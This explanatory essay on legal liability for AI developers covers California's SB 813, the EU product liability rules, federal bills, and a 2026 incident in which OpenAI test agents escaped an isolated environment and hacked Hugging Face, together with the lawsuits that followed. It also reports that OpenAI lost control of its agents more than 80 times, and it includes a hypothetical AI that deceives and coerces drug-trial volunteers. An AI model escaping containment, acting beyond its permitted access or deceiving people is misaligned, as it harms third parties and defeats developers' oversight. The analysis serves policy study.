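SB 813 originally proposed a strong compliance defence. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March 2025 version, describes civil immunity for harm caused by AI models certified by private bodies that the attorney general would choose. The developer of a certified model would have had little to fear from lawsuits, even if the certifier's standard was low.

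The governor signed a very different law on 9 September 2026. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must create a process by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. Developers don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit carried out to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Failing to meet a standard doesn't create liability on its own.

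This stays close to the usual American rule on compliance with safety standards. But SB 813 makes it harder for a judge to exclude an audit from the trial, which could help either side. The developer can show the jury that it paid for an outside check, and the plaintiff can ask what the auditors warned about and whether anyone acted on it. A developer that expects unfavorable findings might therefore prefer not to commission an audit, which a voluntary scheme allows.

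The act is also meant to avoid what went wrong at the peanut plant in Georgia. An auditor may accept payment from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result, and the company can't control the auditor's conclusions. The developer still chooses the auditor, however, and can choose another one next year. The 2025 version of AB 1405 required auditors to enrol with the state before auditing AI systems. Illinois's SB 315 also provides for audits. A compulsory audit, like a compulsory study of a solvent, would prevent the developer from choosing not to investigate.

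### Europe's strict liability for software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product, settling by statute what *Garcia* left open. If a defective product kills or injures someone, the manufacturer is strictly liable, and injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. The directive also covers damage to property and the loss of data that the victim didn't use professionally. It sets no cap on damages. It exempts free and open-source software unless someone supplies it in the course of business.

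The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured in 2027 by a program released in 2025 may therefore have to rely on the old directive, which didn't mention software. But a substantial update can count as a new product, and AI companies update their models often.

A victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be very hard for an outsider to do with a large neural network. To ease this burden, the directive lets the court order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Some breaches of the AI Act might qualify, which would give the act an indirect role in compensation. Where technical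 complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court may presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely.

Developers keep some defences. A company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict it. This defence could matter a great deal for models whose behaviour surprises their developers. The victim's own fault may also reduce what the manufacturer owes, but a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't.

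Businesses can't claim under the directive. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive, which companies could also have used. In some cases, it would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A company harmed by someone else's AI system must therefore rely on national law, which differs among the 27 member states.

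### Proposals in Congress

Federal law could change most of this, in either direction. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't displace state law on its own, so he also asked his staff to draft a federal framework for Congress. The resulting recommendations, in March 2026, included barring states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. Depending on its wording, such a law could end claims like those over the Florida shooting while leaving Wan's parents free to sue.

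Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from liability when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use AI in their work and a client is harmed. To qualify, a developer would have to publish details of how its model works and where it fails, and it would still be liable for recklessness. The shield makes some economic sense because the professional can check the model's answer and usually carries insurance. The bill wouldn't affect claims by patients who ask a chatbot directly, without a professional to check the answer or carry insurance.

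The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would extend liability instead. It would classify AI systems as products nationwide and let victims, state attorneys general and the federal government sue over defective design or inadequate warnings. States could keep stronger rules. Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

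### The Hugging Face breach as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment that was supposed to be isolated and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved roughly 700 agents. Supporters of both regulation and liability had been warning about this kind of accident. OpenAI, the developer, was in charge of the system at the time, rather than a user.

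Hugging Face has the clearest claim. Federal and California computer crime laws let a computer's owner sue someone who breaks into it, if the break-in causes enough loss. However, the defendant must have acted intentionally or knowingly, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. AB 316 stops OpenAI from blaming its agents' autonomy, but a plaintiff would still have to prove what OpenAI's employees knew. Negligence would fit the facts better, since a plaintiff would only have to show that the company should have foreseen an escape and guarded against it.

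Other businesses would have trouble suing for negligence if all they lost was money. In 2019, the Supreme Court of California rejected claims by businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles suburb, because the leak hadn't injured the owners or damaged their property. A firm that lost a few days' sales because a platform it relied on was offline would face the same obstacle. An attack that spread across thousands of companies could therefore cause a lot of harm that nobody would have to compensate.

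A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, filed the first known lawsuit on 29 September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that Hugging Face isn't a party and that the group wants a court order, not damages. The group owned none of the computers, so it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law. It argues that it has standing because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the attack. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, but that association was responding to an insurer's policy that directly affected its members.

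The group alleges that people at OpenAI caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group points to the company's decision to switch off cyber safeguards and give the agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a broader case on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and asks the court to treat the company's testing as a public nuisance. Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and had missed or ignored signs of earlier escapes. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a challenge that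 every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That reply could help OpenAI show that it followed industry custom, but it also makes it harder for OpenAI to claim that nobody foresaw the risk.

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI has told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named, the penalty would be only $400,000. For misleading statements, California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people reached, which could produce a far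 larger sum. For now, an order changing how OpenAI tests its models looks like the greater threat. Neither lawsuit asks for damages for Hugging Face.

Much of the story came out without a lawsuit. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and later published technical and independent reports. It wasn't clearly required to do so, because under SB 53 losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although another category covers some models that deceive their developers. OpenAI couldn't have kept the incident secret for long, because the victim already knew. The nonprofit then used OpenAI's account in its complaint, so other developers may decide to publish less.

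Public investigators got the figure of 80 incidents but say they got little else. Bonta had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He alleges that the company responded with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed his office several times. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack.

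In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), the law professor Daniel Ho says that discovery in the state's case could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow, who has covered many cases against technology companies, agrees that lawsuits can reveal a lot, but only if the parties don't settle before trial. An attorney general has less reason than an injured family to accept money in exchange for silence. But OpenAI will probably ask the court to keep details of its models and security confidential, and some of those details could help someone repeat the attack.

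## Frontier AI: arguments about which lessons carry over

Courts may take years to decide the claims over the Hugging Face breach. Legislators who want rules sooner have to reason from other industries, and scholars disagree about which lessons apply. Most would use both regulation and liability for frontier AI developers, but they disagree about which to rely on more and who should pay when a developer can't.

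### Shavell's four points applied to AI developers

Shavell's four points were knowledge of the risk, ability to pay, the chance of a lawsuit and administrative cost.

Developers know far more than any agency about how they train and test their models, which favours liability. But Shavell's argument depends on the injurer understanding the danger, as the man felling a tree in his garden does. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that researchers don't fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them. Much of the relevant knowledge won't exist until a developer pays for the research.

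Even if developers estimate risk correctly on average, the one with the lowest estimate may release a model that is too dangerous. Suppose five companies could each release a similar model that would earn $1 billion but has a 3% chance of causing $50 billion in damages. Expected damages are $1.5 billion, so nobody should release it. The companies estimate the chance at 1%, 2.5%, 3%, 3.5% and 5%. Their estimates average 3%, but the company that estimates 1% expects to pay only $500 million and goes ahead. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the most overoptimistic bidder wins. They consider it a strong reason to require certain precautions of every developer, whatever its own estimate of the risk.

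Whether a developer could pay depends on the size of the accident. Trout takes $20 billion as roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Based on figures from mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay that much in damages. Most AI start-ups would probably go bankrupt, though OpenAI and Anthropic might survive by raising more money. OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion at the time and has more than doubled since. Even so, no developer could pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe. Judges also sometimes refuse to impose liability that they regard as enormous or indeterminate.

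Trout doesn't think lack of assets is the main problem. He guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, because they believe they are in a race to decide humanity's future. In a survey he cites, about 70% of machine-learning researchers said that safety research should have a higher priority. His guess about the executives is only an intuition, but if he is right, Shavell's model, in which firms care only about their costs, leaves out an important motive.

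The chance of a lawsuit depends partly on how easily the victim can trace the harm. A chatbot's user may have a complete record of its advice, but someone who loses money because a thief stole her bank login may never learn that the thief used AI, or which company made it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, still expects most AI harms to be easier to trace than those of climate change, where nobody can connect a particular flood to a particular power station. He therefore prefers liability to a tax on AI risk.

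Ball reports that only about half of what defendants pay in tort cases reaches victims. The federal programme for people injured by vaccines, which pays without a lawsuit, delivers about 85%. Liability needs no routine inspections, but this advantage is smaller when there are only a handful of firms to inspect. Ball worries that Congress may not fund regulation. The office that enforces export controls on AI chips has been short of money even though both parties support its work.

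Liability is therefore most useful for harms such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, where the company can pay damages and a record of the conversation exists, and least useful for catastrophes.

### Weil's case for putting liability first

Weil, a law professor, wrote in reply to van der Merwe and colleagues, who give tort only a supporting role. He thinks the basic problem is that developers impose risks on other people without bearing the cost, and that liability addresses this directly. Rules can go out of date, and they are better at making companies adopt known precautions than look for new ones. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to look for new precautions.

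Weil concedes that ordinary damages can't deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer. He proposes charging the developer for that risk when a smaller accident reveals it. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it tricks or coerces people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would award each of the hundred $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation, so that the punitive damages total $2 billion.

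To give developers the right incentive, the award also has to reflect how rarely such accidents happen. Let *E* be the expected uninsurable harm from a practice, and let *p* be the chance that the practice causes an accident small enough to pay for. The developer pays punitive damages *D* only with probability *p*, so the right award is

*D* = *E* / *p*.

If a practice creates $10 million of expected uninsurable harm and has a 1% chance of causing a compensable accident, the added damages should be $1 billion per accident, because a 1% chance of paying $1 billion costs the developer $10 million on average. In the drug trial, $2 billion would be the right figure only if an accident had been certain. If one in ten such trials went wrong this way, the award should be $20 billion.

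Under this formula, the proposal stops working if small accidents are too unlikely. If the chance of a small accident is 0.01% instead of 1%, the award rises to $100 billion, and many developers would be judgment-proof again. A company that could pay $20 billion would face the right incentive only if *p* were at least one in 2,000. Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if catastrophes come without smaller "warning shots", though he sees no strong reason to expect that.

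He also concedes that the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents might do little to prevent catastrophes. If a developer halves *p* to 0.5% and leaves *E* unchanged, its expected payment falls to $5 million unless the jury knows to double the award.

Courts normally allow punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to award a large multiple of the compensation. The award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation. State courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, as he proposes. The limit on multiples is harder to change because it comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process, which a state can't override.

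A jury would also have to estimate the expected harm from a disaster that didn't happen. Weil replies that regulators face the same problem earlier, before anyone has seen the system fail. But regulators often need less precision. To decide whether to require a $1 million safety test, an agency needs to know only that the test prevents more than $1 million of expected harm. A jury using Weil's method needs a specific figure, and an estimate that is ten times too high makes the award ten times too high.

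### Negligence or strict liability

In a 2026 law review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for developers' liability. He was also one of the three authors Weil was replying to.

His main objection to strict liability is that developers don't capture all the benefits of their models. Suppose a model would earn its developer $1 billion and bring the public another $5 billion in benefits, but criminals would use it to do $2 billion of harm that no reasonable precaution could prevent. Society would gain $4 billion from the model, but a developer that had to pay for the misuse would lose $1 billion and wouldn't release it. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable precautions wouldn't have to pay for the misuse, so it could release the model.

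Weil would subsidise the benefits instead, through grants, tax credits or prizes, and leave the developer to pay for the harm. Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model depends on ruling out such subsidies. Congress has allocated billions of dollars to AI, as Weil notes, but a subsidy for AI in general doesn't reward the release of a particular useful model.

Weil also argues that negligence requires only well-established precautions. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that suggests this is overstated. In 1932, an American court held that a tugboat owner had breached its duty of care by not carrying a working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. However, radios were already available to buy, while AI developers may need to invent some of the precautions that the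 most capable models require. Strict liability gives them a better incentive to do so than negligence does.

Negligence has the advantage of covering more situations than product liability. A developer can be careless with a model it uses only internally, fails to protect from theft, or gives away, even though it hasn't sold a product in any of these cases.

Ramakrishnan would still extend negligence law in two ways. First, he would require developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from doing things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. Courts rarely allow negligence claims for purely financial or emotional harm, so a customer defrauded by an AI sales agent might currently have no claim against the developer, even if it was careless. Second, he would let juries infer carelessness from a model's behaviour alone in some cases, such as when a chatbot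 encourages a child to commit suicide, so the family wouldn't need an expert to show what went wrong in training. For the worst malfunctions, this would bring negligence fairly close to strict liability.

Even with these changes, Ramakrishnan doesn't think liability is enough. Society depends on developers to discover the risks of their own models, and the threat of lawsuits discourages them from investigating and disclosing those risks. He therefore wants the government or neutral experts to check that developers do both.

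### Capped liability and compulsory insurance

Trout's proposal, modeled on nuclear power, covers "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable for these, up to a cap, whether or not it was at fault, and would have to buy insurance. It would pay a premium now instead of facing an uncertain bill later. Insurance would also restrain overconfident companies, because the premium depends on the insurer's view of the risk.

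Weil also supports compulsory insurance, with requirements that rise as models become more dangerous, but he opposes a cap on liability. He argues that the Price-Anderson Act's cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing disasters. Regulators know how to make reactors safe, but nobody knows how to make AI systems safe at every level of capability. He therefore wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

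Trout argues for a liability cap because bankruptcy limits liability anyway and insurance premiums would otherwise be prohibitive. He doubts that raising the cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would only make them scale back their work. Weil might welcome that for the riskiest systems, since he thinks slower development is often desirable.

Insurers currently offer nothing close to such amounts. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts OpenAI's cover at about $300 million. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. Specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from business policies. The exclusions matter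 most to companies that use AI, but they suggest that insurers doubt they can price the risk.

Cyber insurance is the usual precedent. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff treat it as a warning in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). Trout cites their paper when he predicts that insurers would weaken catastrophic AI cover with exclusions. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, according to CSIS, and insurers still never developed a proper way to verify their customers' security. Yet CSIS also claims that insurers' requirements determined how companies handled cybersecurity in practice. Both statements can be true if customers filled in insurers' questionnaires and bought the required software without anyone checking that it worked. AI developers might likewise improve their paperwork to satisfy insurers without becoming safer.

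Trout is more hopeful. He finds that insurers have priced nuclear accidents well, and cyber risks fairly well, because they knew what kinds of events could happen. They did badly with terrorism before September 2001, and with business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic, because they had overlooked those risks. This is some evidence that insurers could price AI catastrophes that experts have already described, but not that they would prevent them, since an insurer can profit from a risk without reducing it.

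He accepts that a badly designed requirement would achieve little. If thousands of businesses had to buy modest cover for every kind of AI accident, insurers would compete on price and wait for claims data. He would instead require a few major developers to insure only against catastrophes. They would use a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, and couldn't meet the requirement through their own insurance subsidiaries.

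### A reactor-style pool for five developers

The second layer of nuclear insurance comes to about $15 billion because operators pledge about $158 million for each of 95 reactors. To match it, five AI developers would each have to pledge $3 billion, which is 19 times the pledge per reactor and ten times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. If an accident bankrupted the developer that caused it, a fifth of the money would be lost when victims needed it. Losing one reactor's contribution would shrink the nuclear pool by about 1%.

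Having few members also makes each member's costs less predictable. Let σ be the standard deviation of one member's yearly losses, a measure of how much they vary, and let ρ be the correlation between the losses of any two members. In a pool of *n* similar members, the standard deviation of the average loss per member is

σ · √((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*).

Suppose the members of a pool share losses equally, and each member's own losses have a standard deviation of σ. If losses are unrelated, the standard deviation of each member's share is about 10% of σ with 95 members and 45% with five. If the correlation between members' losses is 0.5, it is 71% with 95 members and 77% with five. Recruiting more developers would therefore do little to reduce each member's risk if they tended to fail together.

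Several developers might well have accidents in the same year, because they train similar models by similar methods, and an attack that works on one model may work on others. Suppose each of the five developers has a 2% chance per year of a $15 billion accident. If the accidents are independent, two or more will happen in the same year about once in 260 years. If a shared flaw always causes all five together, this will happen about once in 50 years, and victims will then have $75 billion of claims against a $15 billion pool.

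A single faulty model could also cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. CSIS compares this to terrorism or a pandemic, which ordinary insurance handles badly for the same reason. It recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop, modeled on Price-Anderson, for losses too large for private insurers.

An advantage of a small pool is that each developer would pay a fifth of the cost of a rival's accident, so it would have a much stronger reason than a reactor owner to demand inspections. But most of the utilities that founded INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, were regional monopolies with little to fear from showing each other their plants. AI developers compete for the same customers, and Ball warns that sharing safety information directly could break antitrust law. He thinks a neutral body should handle the sharing, as the industry's Frontier Model Forum has begun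 to do.

### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Ball proposes a voluntary scheme that would offer AI developers protection from liability as an incentive to join. The government would license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers every year. If a customer misused a certified developer's model and hurt someone, the victim couldn't sue the developer unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. California's SB 813 began as a similar scheme.

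The protection covers only misuse. Ball thinks a developer should probably be liable if its model escaped during testing and began defrauding people. His plan would therefore not block claims like those over the Hugging Face breach.

He justifies the exemption for misuse by comparing AI with electricity and telephones. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and AI will have at least as many uses as the telephone. Because intelligence plays a part in everything people do, he argues, almost any misuse of it is foreseeable, and a developer could become liable for much of the crime in society. Kierans and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from nuclear power, where a plant with inadequate security remains liable for harm that outsiders cause.

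Whether a supplier should be liable for misuse depends on whether it can detect and prevent that misuse at a reasonable cost, so neither comparison settles the question. A power company can't tell whether a customer is using electricity to heat a house or run a scam. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers can look for suspicious requests, and Ball includes such monitoring among the safeguards he wants. The comparison with electricity is therefore a weak argument for completely exempting developers from liability for ordinary carelessness with these models.

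Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are more like electricity, because the developer can't monitor their use and users can remove the safeguards. Ball fears that negligence law would amount to strict liability for these models, because a victim's lawyer could always argue that a closed model would have been safer. If the developer discovers a danger after release, it can't recall the copies the way a carmaker can recall a brake hose. Care before release therefore matters more, which favours testing requirements over lawsuits.

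Weil also thinks open models may need direct regulation. If one company's open model helps its rivals catch up, and another company then cuts corners to stay ahead, no court would hold the first company liable for the resulting accident.

Ball wants certifiers to compete so that they keep costs down and try new methods. But developers might then choose the most lenient one, much as the peanut company's owner paid for his own audit. Under Ball's proposal, the government can revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the protection for all its clients. This threat is weaker in an industry with so few companies. If one certifier covered three of the five largest developers, officials might hesitate to expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once. Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that this kind of protection would freeze safety practices while the field is still young.

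### Testing the lessons industry by industry

Kierans and colleagues describe a disagreement about how much AI law should copy other industries. Some people would transfer whole systems of control with minor changes, while Kierans and colleagues would match each legal tool to the kind of harm it handles best. They also cite research by Rismani and colleagues, which found that engineers' methods for finding hazards in aircraft and medical devices worked on machine-learning systems too. The methods needed continuous monitoring after release to remain workable.

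Without such a test, an analogy can show that an arrangement is possible and suggest what it depends on, but it can't show how much safer the arrangement would make AI, especially when nobody has measured how much it helped in the original industry. It's more useful to ask whether AI meets the conditions each lesson depends on.

| Industry | Lesson | Condition behind it | Does frontier AI meet it? |
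|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Collect reports of honest mistakes without punishing people | Many people see mistakes and can report them without their names becoming known | Partly |
| Nuclear power | Make operators share the cost of each other's accidents | Many similar plants that seldom fail together, little rivalry and a strong regulator | Mostly not |
| Driving | Charge careless customers more for insurance | Frequent accidents and conduct that insurers can observe | For everyday harm only |
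| Food | Keep evidence that connects a victim to the source | The harm leaves a trace that investigators can match to a supplier | Often for models on developers' servers, rarely for open weights |

CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents, modeled on aviation's reporting system. OpenAI's record of losing control of its agents suggests that there would be plenty to report. But removing names from reports would give less protection in AI than in aviation. There are many pilots but only a handful of frontier AI developers, so readers could often guess which company a report came from. Legal protection for the people who file reports would therefore matter more than anonymity.

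Aircraft certification is harder to copy, because it depends on a design that stays the same after approval. Ball notes that developers adjust their models almost weekly. Some laws defined the most advanced models by features such as the computing power used in training, and these definitions did not cover newer reasoning models. Ball would regulate the company and its safety practices instead of each model. Courts have more trouble keeping up, since a verdict may concern a model that the developer withdrew years earlier. Weil proposes that legislatures settle the liability rules in advance, because companies respond to the damages they expect without waiting for a judgment.

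The lesson from nuclear power mostly doesn't carry over to frontier AI, for the same reasons that weaken the five-member pool. American AI developers also have no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to back up their inspections of one another.

Chatbots make enough small mistakes that insurers could base AI developers' premiums on them, as they do with drivers, but a low error rate could earn a developer a discount without making a catastrophe less likely. A driver who speeds is more likely to have both minor and fatal crashes, whereas a model that rarely gives bad advice could still be good at helping someone build a weapon.

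The lesson from food is the easiest to apply. A developer's logs can connect a harmful answer to a particular version of a model, much as bacterial DNA can connect an illness to a particular food. A law could require developers to keep these logs for a set period, with limits to protect users' privacy. The logs would help regulators and victims, but only when someone can connect the harm to a conversation. Developers also have no logs of conversations when people download an open model and run it themselves.

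### Harms that no court could compensate

Some harms fall outside tort law even when everyone knows who caused them. If AI-generated lies change the result of an election, no voter has a physical injury or damaged property to sue over. Van der Merwe and colleagues want regulators to require precautions against such interference, and Weil agrees that liability can't handle it.

Compensation would be meaningless after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts or killed most of the people who might sue. Weil's punitive damages are one attempt to make developers pay for that risk while they still can. Trout suggests that measures against insurable catastrophes may also reduce the risk of worse ones, if both have the same causes. For risks that no private insurer would cover, he proposes that the government charge developers a premium based on the danger they create and spend some of the money on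 safety.

That premium is in effect a tax on risk. Unlike punitive damages, it doesn't depend on a smaller accident happening first. But officials would have to estimate the danger before seeing the system fail, and Weil rejected a tax on AI risk because he thinks it would be hard to work out how much each developer's actions add to that risk.
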